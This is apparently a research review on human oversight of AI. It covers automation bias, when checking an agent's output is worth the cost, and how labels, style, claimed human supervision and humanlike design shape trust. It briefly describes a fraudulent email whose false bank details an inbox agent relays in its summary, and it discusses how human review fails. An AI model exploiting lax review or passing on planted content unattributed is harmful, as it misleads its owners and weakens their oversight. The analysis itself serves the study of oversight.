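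Participants could choose whether to consult the model, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*. According to its registration, *Trust or Verify?*, the trial aimed to measure the extent of automation bias. But both groups had ChatGPT, and no physicians worked unaided. Good advice may have raised the comparison group's scores, in which case a physician who ignored a faulty recommendation would still have scored lower. Only the harm from following bad advice is automation bias, but the 14-point difference may also include the loss of good advice.

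Jovchevski and colleagues describe a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025) that separates these better because the specialists also made estimates without the AI. Twenty-eight specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. In 38 of 560 AI-assisted estimates, or 7%, they gave up a correct assessment for the AI's wrong one. In another 29, they changed their estimate for the better. Time pressure didn't make the harmful changes more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger.

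Rates of automation bias were also low in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared members of the US public with West Point cadets. Participants made an identification, received advice from an AI, and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. Both groups more often rejected correct advice, an error known as algorithm aversion. The experiment measured only errors of commission, so it can't show whether the cadets would have noticed something the AI failed to mention.

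The 7% and 9.0% count only harmful switches, whereas the mammogram figures count every wrong answer given after wrong advice, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The tasks also differed in difficulty, and the radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

It is also unclear whether people follow wrong advice because it comes from a machine. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026), 295 people judged whether 80 faces were real or synthetic. Each face came with guidance that the researchers attributed either to an AI or to humans, and half of it was wrong. On average, participants agreed with the AI guidance on 48.4 faces and with the human guidance on 46.9, but the difference was not significant. In the AI group, people with more positive attitudes towards AI were worse at telling real faces from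 synthetic ones. In the human group, trust in other people made no difference. The finding about attitudes is a correlation, but it suggests that automation bias may vary more between people than an average shows.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools. It cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's annotations. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's errors when doing so took extra work, and when they had a favourable view of AI. The effect of extra work raises the question of how much effort people ought to make.

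### When checking is worth the cost

Nobody should check everything, so not checking is a mistake only when a check would have been worth the time and effort. Let q be the chance that an output is wrong, d the chance that a check finds the error if there is one, L the loss from an error that gets through, and c the time and effort a check takes.

Without a check, the expected loss is q × L. With a check, the person pays c and still suffers the loss when the check misses the error, so the expected cost is c + q × (1 − d) × L. Checking is better when

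c + q × (1 − d) × L < q × L

which simplifies to

q × d × L > c

Suppose the owner of an inbox needs 30 seconds to check a reply and values their time at $30 an hour, so the cost of a check, c, is $0.25. A check finds half of all errors, and a wrong reply costs $50 to put right. If q is the probability that a reply is wrong, checking is worthwhile when q × 0.5 × $50 is more than $0.25, so q must be above 1%. If the agent gets one reply in 200 wrong, a check saves only $0.125 on average, which is less than it costs, so an owner who reads none of the replies is not biased. If the agent gets one in 25 wrong, a check saves $1 on average and is worthwhile.

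The threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss and the owner's chance of spotting an error. For a reply that could lose a $5,000 contract, checking is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds 0.01%. But if the owner would spot only one error in ten, perhaps because the reply is about a technical matter, the threshold for a $50 loss rises to 5%. Checking is less worthwhile when it catches fewer errors, so a vendor who makes an agent's actions easier to understand also makes it worthwhile to check more of them.

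In the flight simulator, participants could check an instruction by glancing at an accurate gauge, which would almost always have revealed a mistake (d close to 1). About 6% of instructions were wrong, so a glance was worthwhile if avoiding a mistake was worth more than about 17 times the effort of looking. That would be true for any real pilot. But a mistake had almost no consequences for students whose course credit didn't depend on the gauges, so the 65% error rate may partly reflect how little was at stake. In the physicians' trial, checking would easily have been worthwhile for one group because half of the recommendations it received were faulty. But those physicians knew ChatGPT from ordinary use, where they had no reason to expect such a high error rate.

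The formula treats q as known, but people often have no good way to learn it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed a series of questions with a language model that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust a consistently right model 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the consistently wrong model persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the consistently right one. The models argued their case over several minutes, so the result is partly about persuasion, but it shows that people don't learn a system's error rate from using it if nobody tells them which answers were wrong.

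The owner of an inbox could estimate q by checking a random sample of replies, but confirming a low error rate takes many checks. If checks find half of all errors, the owner would need to check about 600 replies and find nothing wrong to be 95% confident that q was below 1%. At 25 cents per check, that would cost $150. The estimate would hold only while the agent and its work stayed the same. A new model, a new kind of task or an outsider's tampering could change q without the owner knowing.

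### Negligence and deference

The rule covers the decision whether to check the evidence, but some people check it and follow the system anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which someone follows a system without consulting easily available contradictory evidence, from strong automation bias, in which the person considers that evidence and still follows the system.

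They regard the weak form as negligence when the stakes are high, which fits the rule fairly well. Since *United States v. Carroll Towing* in 1947, American courts have sometimes judged negligence by comparing the burden of a precaution with the probability of harm multiplied by its size, which is nearly the same calculation. But the person who skips a check is often not the one who suffers the loss. A loan officer saves half a minute by skipping a check, but the applicant may lose a business as a result. The officer applies the rule honestly only if L includes the applicant's loss.

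Strong automation bias is a failure to use what a check has found. In the flight simulator, anyone who saw the gauge and still followed the computer was plainly wrong, because they knew the gauges were always right. The pathologists' errors were less clear-cut, since both they and the AI could be mistaken. A pathologist who believes the AI is right more often when the two disagree has good reason to defer to it, and will sometimes be wrong as a result.

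Jovchevski and colleagues reject this objection. They argue that whether trust is calibrated depends on what the system can do, not on how confident the user feels. They imagine a loan officer who judges an applicant creditworthy, without much confidence, and then defers to an AI that rates the applicant high-risk. The officer knows that the AI's training data included too few people with irregular incomes, like this applicant. They say that if the decision turns out to be wrong, it was biased no matter how unsure the officer felt.

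The example is persuasive because the officer had a reason to doubt the AI in this case. Without one, deferring to a more accurate system would be reasonable even when it led to a mistake. The pathology study doesn't show whether the specialists had such reasons. It classified their changes of mind by whether the result was right, and they couldn't have known that in advance.

Better evidence for strong automation bias comes from a trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe. Participants first judged from another player's record whether that player would cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% cooperated when they received no advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was attributed to an AI. Many who received the AI advice acted against a firm view they had already formed from the evidence.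 The same advice attributed to an expert had no significant effect.

Jovchevski and colleagues accept deference where a system reliably outperforms people on tasks that people can't verify, or could verify only in an unreasonably long time. They object on moral grounds to deference in decisions with grave consequences for others. A person who approves such a decision should be able to justify it by the facts of the case, and the system's record of usually being right is not enough. Under the checking rule, that record would be enough whenever the numbers were favourable.

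Which side of the disagreement is right depends on why a human is involved. If the purpose is only to reduce errors, as it is for most of what a mail agent does, the rule is a suitable standard. But if someone who is refused a loan or targeted in a war is owed a decision by a person who has considered their case, a low error rate doesn't meet that obligation.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

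Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt quick acceptance of an AI's answer, for example by requiring people to give their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of these designs with 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals. In one, participants decided first and could then revise their answer. In another, they had to wait for the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they saw it only if they asked. Together, the forcing designs reduced overreliance compared with simply showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking. Participants liked the most effective designs least. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites the study as evidence that deciding first reduces overreliance.

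Reducing overreliance doesn't necessarily improve judgement. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022), veterinary radiologists examined X-rays with an AI's help. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. In signal detection terms, this looks more like a change in response bias than an improvement in sensitivity. People may be defending an answer they have already given.

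Considerable overreliance also remains when people commit to an answer first. Some of the pathologists and some of the cadets changed a right answer to a wrong one after forming their own judgement. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues answered all 30 questions before discussing five of them, yet the consistently wrong model still persuaded them about half the time when they had no feedback. None of these experiments compared deciding first with seeing the advice first, so they don't measure how much deciding first helps. Jones and colleagues also found that people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted persuasion best, which suggests that forcing designs may be least effective for the people who need them most.

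The method suits diagnosis better than answering messages, because an owner who had to draft every reply before seeing the agent's would have no reason to use the agent. In a lighter version, the owner might write down the agreed price before seeing the draft, but only for the few messages where a wrong figure would be expensive.

### Article 14 and the limits of awareness

Article 14 of the EU AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, which it describes as the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, to design them so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of this tendency, understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. These duties were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission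 proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An ordinary mail agent would not usually count as high-risk.

People can be aware of a bias and still have it. The physicians in the 2025 trial had spent 20 hours learning about AI and its errors, but faulty advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the course reduced this effect.

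A second experiment by Skitka tested whether awareness of automation bias reduces it. In the same kind of flight simulation, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Some received the usual instructions, some were told that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and some also heard an explanation of omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. With the usual instructions, participants made an average of 3.84 errors of commission out of a possible six. The explanation reduced the average to 2.59, but participants who heard it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. It had no significant effect on errors of omission. Neither a second crew member nor the word "Verify" beside every instruction significantly reduced either type of error.

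The difference between the two kinds of error makes sense because a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check. An omission gives no signal, so avoiding it requires constant monitoring. A warning about automation bias might lead an inbox owner to check the agent's drafts more closely, but it would do little to help them notice messages the agent never mentions.

Alberdi (2009) argues that the word "over-reliance" can mislead because it suggests that the user's attitude is at fault, which makes training seem the natural remedy. Errors with other causes need different remedies. Jovchevski and colleagues report that, in an earlier flight simulation, holding people accountable for their overall accuracy reduced both kinds of error, whereas holding them accountable only for following the moving target did not. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in personnel selection, cites the same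 line of research to support making people responsible for the quality of their decisions. Under the checking rule, accountability makes the person who decides whether to check bear more of the loss.

People can also check more selectively if they know which outputs are doubtful. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained to use AI. All could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, and a rating and traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers produced the ratings and lights by averaging the judgements of three other language models. The physicians who saw these additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't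 separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Also, if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician will see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis.

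## Source credibility

The usual explanation is that fluent, confident output makes an agent seem credible, so people accept suggestions they would otherwise question. The evidence comes almost entirely from studies of written advice and arguments, such as a loan recommendation or a comment under a news story, and no experiment in this section let an AI system take actions.

### Expertise and honesty

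Source credibility has two parts, expertise and honesty, and a source can have one without the other. A mortgage broker may know the market well but earn a commission on the more expensive loan, while a friend may be honest but know nothing about mortgages.

In the classic experiment, reported in *The influence of source credibility on communication effectiveness*, Hovland and Weiss (1951) gave students identical articles attributed to sources they either trusted or distrusted. An article on atomic submarines, for example, was attributed to either the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer or the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Students at first discounted what the distrusted sources said, but weeks later they had separated the content from its source, and much of their scepticism had faded. Psychologists call this the sleeper effect.

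Fogg and Tseng (1999), in *The Elements of Computer Credibility*, applied the idea of source credibility to computers. They treat credibility as something users perceive, so a program's credibility may not match its reliability. They call it a gullibility error when users believe a program they shouldn't, and an incredulity error when users dismiss one they should believe.

Sundar (2008) added the "machine heuristic", a mental shortcut by which people assume that machines are accurate and objective because they are machines. It could raise both parts of credibility, since a machine seems less likely to make mistakes and seems to have no reason to lie. Five experiments by Hwang, Lee and Yoon, in *Something Smells Fishy*, are consistent with the effect on perceived honesty. When a sales assistant was obviously trying to persuade them, shoppers found the message more credible from an AI than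 from a human. This shortcut is risky because a shop that earns commission on loans can build its AI to sell the more expensive one, even though the AI itself earns nothing.

### Label, style and track record

People can base their judgement of a source on three kinds of information:

- The label is who or what the reader believes is speaking.
- The style is how the message reads, including its fluency, how confident it sounds and whether it cites anything.
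- The track record is how often the source has been right.

A mail agent might be named "Legal Assistant", write crisp paragraphs that cite clause 4.2 of a contract, and have given correct replies for six months. Only the record of correct replies is direct evidence of accuracy, because a vendor could change the name and the prose in an afternoon without making the agent any better at contracts.

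A track record that people are only told about is closer to a label than one they observe. *In search of a Goldilocks zone for credible AI* (Allan, Oren and colleagues, 2021) showed participants household scenes and then tested their memory, with a partner suggesting answers. Some participants believed the partner was an AI and others believed it was human. They were told that the partner was right in either six or eight cases out of ten, but half of the suggestions were wrong under both descriptions. Participants followed the partner more when they were told it was right in eight cases, and the increase was similar for the AI and the human. They also rated the AI as more reliable than the human, relative to their own memory, although the two were equally accurate.

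A second experiment in the same series tested stated confidence. Each suggestion came with an estimate: "very likely", "likely" or "as likely as not". As before, half of the suggestions at each level were wrong, but participants followed the more confident ones more often. In a third experiment, the researchers made the estimates truthful, and participants followed the more accurate suggestions more often. Participants had no way to tell whether the estimates they saw were truthful. So people use stated confidence, which helps them if the system is well calibrated and misleads them if it isn't.

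*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding et al., 2025) found that people trusted a chatbot's answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. Participants who checked the citations trusted the answers less.

People can also learn from using a system. *The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, describes six studies in which people rated corporate credit with an AI's help over three sessions. Their initial estimates moved closer to the AI's suggestions and became more accurate, though participants remained anchored to their own first impressions. This kind of learning depends on finding out which answers were right, because people otherwise have only the label and the style to go on. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback came to trust a consistently wrong model at least as readily as a consistently right one.

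### Human labels, AI text

Many studies find that people rate advice lower when they think an AI wrote it, but others find that people prefer the AI's advice when they don't know who wrote it.

Legal advice is an example of the second pattern. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders et al., 2025) reports three experiments with 288 people in total. Participants were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's when they didn't know the source, but showed no clear preference when they did. A separate group could tell the two kinds of text apart better than chance when asked to. The participants who didn't know the source may therefore have noticed a difference and liked the model's advice more.

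To see how both patterns can hold, researchers have to vary the real author and the label separately. Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, did this with advice to a friend facing a break-up. They used 50 texts by people and 50 by GPT-4, and told participants that a human had written them, that an AI had, or nothing at all. In the first experiment, 641 people rated how satisfied they would be with the advice on a scale from 1 to 5:

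| Real author | Human label | No label | AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

GPT-4's advice scored higher than the human advice under every label. Even with truthful labels, it scored 3.91 and the human advice 3.64. The AI label lowered ratings slightly for both, but the difference did not reach the researchers' threshold for significance.

That could have been because people overlooked the label. Nearly a third of the original sample couldn't recall what the instructions had said about authorship, and the researchers excluded them. In a second experiment with 500 people, every page repeated the label next to an icon. This time the AI label lowered the quality rating by 0.31 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation (d = 0.26). Actual authorship by GPT-4 raised it by 0.59 points (d = 0.53).

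So the contradiction comes mostly from differences in experimental design. Experiments that change only the label on a fixed text measure the small penalty for the AI label, while experiments that hide the label measure the larger advantage of the AI's writing. In ordinary use, people see AI text labeled as AI, so their opinion of it depends on which effect is bigger.

The advantage in writing may be smaller in other settings, because GPT-4 had instructions to sound human and the researchers picked the texts that earlier readers had found most human. The participants also were not facing a break-up.

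Whether people have to act on the advice may also matter. The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separated people deciding whether to follow advice from bystanders who only evaluated it. Deciders generally preferred human advice, while bystanders showed no significant preference. The preference for humans was weaker when the decision felt remote, for instance because it had little personal relevance. By this distinction, participants in the break-up experiments were bystanders, so one would expect them to mind an AI label less than deciders would.

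### The same financial advice under three labels

*How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha, 2026) separated style from label more strictly. ChatGPT wrote advice on eight financial problems, such as credit card debt, as a neutral AI assistant. The researchers then rewrote each answer by hand in the styles of a certified financial planner and an online forum user, keeping the facts, figures and recommendation the same. Each of the 285 American participants rated four pieces of advice, which carried the matching label, a wrong label or no label.

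The results also appear in Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha's *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026). The two papers report the same design and the same number of participants from the same country, so they evidently analyse the same data and should count as one experiment.

Style had the broader effect. Participants rated the planner's style above the AI style on nine of ten measures, by between 0.20 and 0.47 standard deviations. Those who saw no labels rated it higher on eight of the ten, by up to 0.60. They thought the AI-style advice was harder to read and more likely to mislead someone with little financial knowledge, although it recommended the same thing.

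In the most striking result about labels, AI-style advice scored 0.47 standard deviations higher with an expert label than with no label. If ratings follow a normal curve, a typical rating with the expert label would beat about 68% of those without it. This result covers only two of the ten measures, overall quality and fit to the person's situation, and the researchers present the comparison as descriptive. Only about half of the 93 people in the mislabelled group would have seen AI-style advice with an expert label, and they were compared with 92 people who saw no labels. With groups this small, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The main statistical model gives a similar estimate of 0.42 on the same two measures when AI-style advice had either wrong label, expert or forum.

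In the second paper's analysis of all three styles, an expert label made the source seem more knowledgeable and the message seem somewhat clearer and more fitting. The label didn't significantly reduce worry that the advice might be harmful or misleading. It seems to have affected perceived expertise more than perceived honesty.

The AI style did worse than the planner's here, but AI text did better in the break-up experiments, where "AI style" meant something different. Festor and colleagues used texts GPT-4 wrote to pass as a person's, while Kapadia and colleagues used the flat, impersonal register of a "neutral AI financial assistant". A vendor can just as easily ask a model to write in the planner's style. The account's claim that style affects credibility is right, but it would be wrong to assume that AI systems have one style and that people like it.

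### Flawed arguments under human names

These ratings don't show whether people miss errors, because the financial advice was the same throughout and contained no planted mistakes. *Label Over Logic* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. In the study, 505 people judged the logic of 32 comments on news stories. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a hasty generalisation. Each person saw either no label or one label throughout: "human", "AI", "human with AI assistance" or "AI with human assistance". The comments were the same in every condition.

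Participants gave sound comments similar ratings whatever the label. The fallacious ones were different:

| Label | Logic rating of fallacious comments (1–5) | Trust in the commenter (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 | 3.69 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 | 3.39 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 | 3.06 |
| AI | 2.53 | 2.93 |
| None | 2.40 | 2.83 |

Sound comments averaged 3.84, so the gap between good and bad arguments shrank to about half a point under a human label. This resembles a loss of sensitivity, in the signal detection sense, more than a general shift towards approval. If human labels had simply made people more generous, ratings of sound comments should also have risen, although they had less room to do so.

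People who saw the two labels that put a human first also finished about three minutes sooner, or roughly six seconds sooner per comment. Nahar and colleagues take this to mean that these people relied on the label instead of examining the argument. That is plausible, but people also move on faster when they see no problem in a comment, so they may have finished sooner because they missed the fallacies.

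The effect is far larger than in the other relabelling experiments, and it would be good to see the experiment repeated. The participants had just read an introduction to logical fallacies and knew they were judging logic, which would normally make people more careful. Labels may therefore mislead people even more when they aren't looking for errors.

In both this experiment and the financial one, an AI label made little difference to ratings compared with no label, but a claim that a person or an expert was behind the text did change them. Perhaps people now suspect that any unlabelled text comes from an AI, though neither experiment tested this. The result is mildly reassuring for someone using an agent that is openly an AI, since the agent doesn't have the label that made people careless.

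### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to bet on forecasts by a statistical model or by a human, for example about how well MBA applicants would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to bet on it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The study shows that people forgive an algorithm's mistakes less readily than a person's, but not that they dislike algorithms from the start.

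*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people moved further towards numerical advice when it was attributed to an algorithm than when the same figures were attributed to other people. The advice concerned quantities such as a stranger's weight or a song's place in the charts. The effect was weaker when participants weighed the algorithm's advice against their own judgement instead of another person's. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who discounted the algorithm's advice and were less accurate as a result.

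These findings are compatible because most participants in the second set of experiments had no record of the algorithm's mistakes. A new user of a mail agent is in the same position and may trust it too much. After one embarrassing email, the user may abandon the agent, even if they make more mistakes than it does.

*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which people were more reluctant to follow algorithms on tasks that seem subjective and in high-stakes decisions, such as medical ones. The meta-analysis found that people prefer human advice mainly when they must act on it. Allan and colleagues found almost no difference between AI and human partners once people had information about accuracy. It therefore seems unlikely that people have a general attitude to algorithms that would predict how they will treat an agent.

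Aversion also arises only from mistakes that people see. An owner may become too suspicious of an agent that gives a client the wrong date if the client complains, but if the agent files an invoice in the wrong folder and nobody looks, the owner trusts it as much as before.

### Credibility borrowed from a human supervisor

Companies often reassure customers that a person supervises their AI. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of such a claim with a large German savings bank. They trained a model to predict which personal loans borrowers would repay. Then 27 of the bank's advisers assessed loans with the model's help and made the final recommendations.

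Next, 130 customers decided whether to invest in each of ten loans, received advice, and decided again. Each had €100 to invest per loan, and at least one participant in ten would be paid according to the outcome of one of their decisions. A third believed the advice came from an AI and a third from an adviser working with an AI. The rest got the adviser's version with no mention of the AI.

On the four loans where the AI and the advisers gave identical advice, customers' final decisions matched that advice 79% of the time when an adviser was involved and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone. Across all ten loans, the difference was 15.5 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The advice was no more accurate with an adviser, as seven of the ten recommendations were right in both versions.

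Customers followed the advice just as often when they believed the adviser had worked alone, which counts against the explanation that they trusted two sources more than one. In an online follow-up, 87 people received identical advice and learned that their adviser, either an AI or a human working with AI, was right about 70% of the time. Their decisions matched the advice in 71% of cases with a human involved and 65% without. Before learning the 70% figure, they had expected a human adviser working alone to be less accurate than that, so they are unlikely to have followed the human because they thought humans were more skilled.

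Yang and colleagues conclude that the human presence made people feel more comfortable with the advice. Psychologists call this a peripheral route to persuasion, because it bypasses the content of the message. In the bank, the effect was clear for riskier loans but not significant for safer ones. The direct evidence for comfort is weaker. It is a correlation between feeling reassured and following the advice, based on a short questionnaire in the follow-up from which the researchers dropped some items.

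Customers who believed an adviser was involved ended up with payoffs an estimated 45% higher, because most of the advice was good. Yang and colleagues warn that the same reassurance would have cost customers money if the advice had been bad.

Mentioning human supervision doesn't always make AI content more credible. *Human in the Loop, or Perceived Oversight* (2026), in the journal *Psychology & Marketing*, reports an experiment in which people read the same investment report under one of four labels: human, opaque AI, AI with a visible method, and human-supervised AI. The labels had small effects on credibility, with human-supervised AI rated lowest, and no effect on how people invested. The label "AI with human assistance" also did little to make the news comments more credible. Participants took it to mean that a person had polished an AI's ideas, and took "human with AI assistance" to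 mean the reverse.

These results are consistent with each other if people care about what the human did. The bank's customers heard about an adviser who had used an AI, which implies that a professional was in charge. The term "human-supervised" doesn't specify who the supervisor was or whether they read anything. A second experiment in the *Psychology & Marketing* study compared five possible reasons why a source might seem credible. The most important was the belief that "someone competent reviewed this work before I saw it."

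Readers usually see only the claim that a person checked an AI's work, not the checking itself. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an essay by psychologists and legal and AI researchers, describes a hypothetical hospital where doctors review the treatment plans of an AI called DocBot. Patients may assume that the doctor will catch mistakes, can explain the plan, has the power to change it and will answer for it. These assumptions may all be false, but the patients would feel just as reassured.

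Even a conscientious reviewer may not help. The essay supposes that DocBot is right in 90% of cases and doctors in 80%. To see what follows, assume that each case has two possible answers and that the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to DocBot's. In 100 cases:

- both are right in 72
- only DocBot is right in 18
- only the doctor is right in 8
- both are wrong in 2.

The doctor and DocBot disagree in 26 cases, and DocBot is right in 18 of them. A doctor who approves everything leaves accuracy at 90%, and one who always insists on their own answer lowers it to 80%. Review improves on DocBot only if the doctor overrules it correctly more often than wrongly. Accuracy can reach at most 98%, if the doctor overrules DocBot only in the eight cases where the doctor is right. Patients in all three hospitals see the same label, "reviewed by a doctor".

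Agents create many opportunities for this mistake. A client who gets a reply from the inbox owner's address will probably assume the owner has at least read it, even if the agent sent it overnight before anyone had. A colleague who sees the sent message may skip their own check because it looks like a decision the owner has already made.

### From judging a text to letting an agent act

Some of these findings should apply to agents because agents also write. When a mail agent asks to delete forty messages, it may describe them as "duplicates already saved in the archive". A fluent explanation could make the request more credible, just as the planner's style raised ratings of the advice on personal finance. The request itself is a list of messages and a delete command, and someone who opens three of the messages is judging evidence that the explanation's wording can't change.

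The comparison between human and AI labels matters less because the owner knows the agent is an AI. Other labels remain, including the vendor's name, a title such as "Security Reviewer" and claims that experts oversee the product. The expert label on the financial advice is the nearest equivalent among these experiments, but it raised opinions of a text, and nobody has shown that a job title gets an agent permission to delete files.

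Believing a source is also different from giving it power to act. The meta-analysis found that people favour humans more when they have to act on advice, which suggests that ratings of text will overstate people's willingness to let an agent act. The bank's customers had real money at stake, but they still made every decision themselves and could ignore the advice on any loan.

With an agent, it can be unclear who the source is. The students who read *Pravda* knew where the article came from, and it took weeks for that knowledge to lose its effect. An agent can remove that knowledge immediately by leaving out the source. Suppose a fraudulent email claims that a supplier has changed its bank account, and the agent writes in its morning summary, "The supplier has new bank details." The owner might have distrusted the email, but the sentence comes from an agent they have good reason to trust.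 The agent's reliability is not evidence that the stranger who wrote the email is honest.

A track record carries over best, provided it covers the same kind of action. The owner also needs to know what the record measures. If they read every draft, it measures how often the agent was right, but if they let the agent send replies unread, it measures only how often somebody complained.

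## Anthropomorphism

The common view is that a conversational, humanlike style leads people to trust an AI agent as they would a person. Researchers have tested versions of this claim with chatbots, robots that give advice and a simulated self-driving car. Only the car acted on its user's behalf, and none of these systems did a task like managing an inbox.

### Cues and perceptions

Anthropomorphism means attributing human characteristics, such as feelings or intentions, to something that isn't human. It differs from the machine features that may prompt it. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, criticise robotics research for often using one word for both. They call the designed features "humanlikeness" and use "anthropomorphism" only for what people infer. Anthropomorphic cues and perceived anthropomorphism differ in the same way.

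Humanlike design and anthropomorphism can each occur without the other. Díaz, Shelby and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* that humanlike design doesn't guarantee anthropomorphism, and that people see happy or sad faces in car headlights. A vendor could call a mail agent Sophie and have it open every summary with "Good morning!", and its owner might still think of it as a mail filter. Another owner might say that a nameless agent "panicked" when it stopped halfway through a job.

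Seeing a machine as humanlike doesn't settle whether to trust it, because the human traits people see in it may be faults. Phillips and de Visser imagine a robot that backs away when someone approaches, which an observer could interpret as fear or politeness. Similarly, two owners may both anthropomorphise a mail agent that asks for confirmation before deleting a folder, but only the one who sees it as conscientious, rather than unsure of itself, has a reason to trust it more.

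The distinction also affects measurement. Many studies use the Godspeed questionnaire. Phillips and de Visser note that its anthropomorphism questions cover both how humanlike a robot looks and what people attribute to it. Giving a chatbot a human photograph could therefore raise its score even if it doesn't change what people think about the chatbot's mind.

### Social responses without belief

In an experiment from the early 1990s, people worked with a computer and then evaluated its performance. They rated it more positively when they answered on that same computer than when they answered on a computer across the room or on paper. They were being polite to it, as they might be to a colleague who asked for feedback in person.

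This experiment began a line of research known as "computers are social actors". *Machines and Mindlessness* (Nass and Moon, 2000) reviews a series of such experiments and concludes that people "mindlessly apply social rules" to computers. Participants applied gender stereotypes to computers and returned favours to them. They also thought that a television set labelled as a specialist showed better programmes than one labelled as a generalist. It took very little to produce these responses. In *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia*, an early study in this line, computer-literate users considered a computer's praise of another computer's work more valid than its praise of its own. They also treated different voices as different agents.

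Nass and Moon argue that anthropomorphism, which they define as a sincere belief that the machine has human qualities, can't explain why people apply social rules to computers. Their participants knew that computers have no feelings. People can follow a social rule out of habit, much as someone might say "sorry" after bumping into a chair.

If Nass and Moon are right, people can apply social rules to an agent without seeing it as humanlike, though the common account treats the two as the same. A warm tone might then raise trust even among people who rate the agent as no more humanlike than before. A fair test therefore has to compare the trust of people who did and didn't receive such cues, not just ask how humanlike the agent seemed.

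The social responses may also fade as a technology becomes familiar. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) repeated the original study and found that participants no longer treated desktop computers as if they were human. Heyselaar suggests that the theory may hold only for emerging technology. In *One size fits all?*, participants acted less prosocially towards robots than people do towards other humans. Neither study tested systems as fluent in conversation as current chatbots, but both make it risky to assume that the findings of the 1990s are permanent.

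### The three-factor theory

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On Seeing Human*, try to explain when people anthropomorphise and when they don't. Their theory has three factors:

- **Knowledge.** People know more about humans than about most other things. When they don't understand how something works, they reason about it from what they know about people.
- **The need to predict.** People who have to deal with something want to know what it will do next, and treating it as a person with goals gives them a way to guess.
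- **The need for company.** People who lack social contact are readier to find it in things that aren't human.

A mail agent could involve all three factors. Its owner probably doesn't know how it chooses its words, needs to guess what it will do with an unusual message, and may be working alone at home. The theory also implies that people will differ in how much they rely on the human analogy. An engineer who builds such systems should need it less, because they have another way to explain the agent's behaviour.

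None of this implies that anthropomorphism increases trust, but *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) gives a reason to expect that it does. The paper argues that patients trust a thoughtful doctor more than a thoughtless one, so a machine that seems able to think and to sense its surroundings should seem better at its job. The argument is about competence, not good intentions. By the same reasoning, the paper says, a robot built to kill should seem more lethal if it appears to think.

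### A self-driving car with a name

Waytz and colleagues tested this on 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove an ordinary car. A second group had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and an experimenter described its features and suggested when to use them. The third group had the same car, but with a name (Iris), a gender and a recorded human voice that delivered nearly the same script as the experimenter.

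Participants rated the car after a six-minute course. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit them in a crash that the researchers had designed to be practically unavoidable. The researchers treated staying calm as a sign of trust, so they recorded changes in the drivers' heart rates and had 42 students rate how startled the drivers looked on video.

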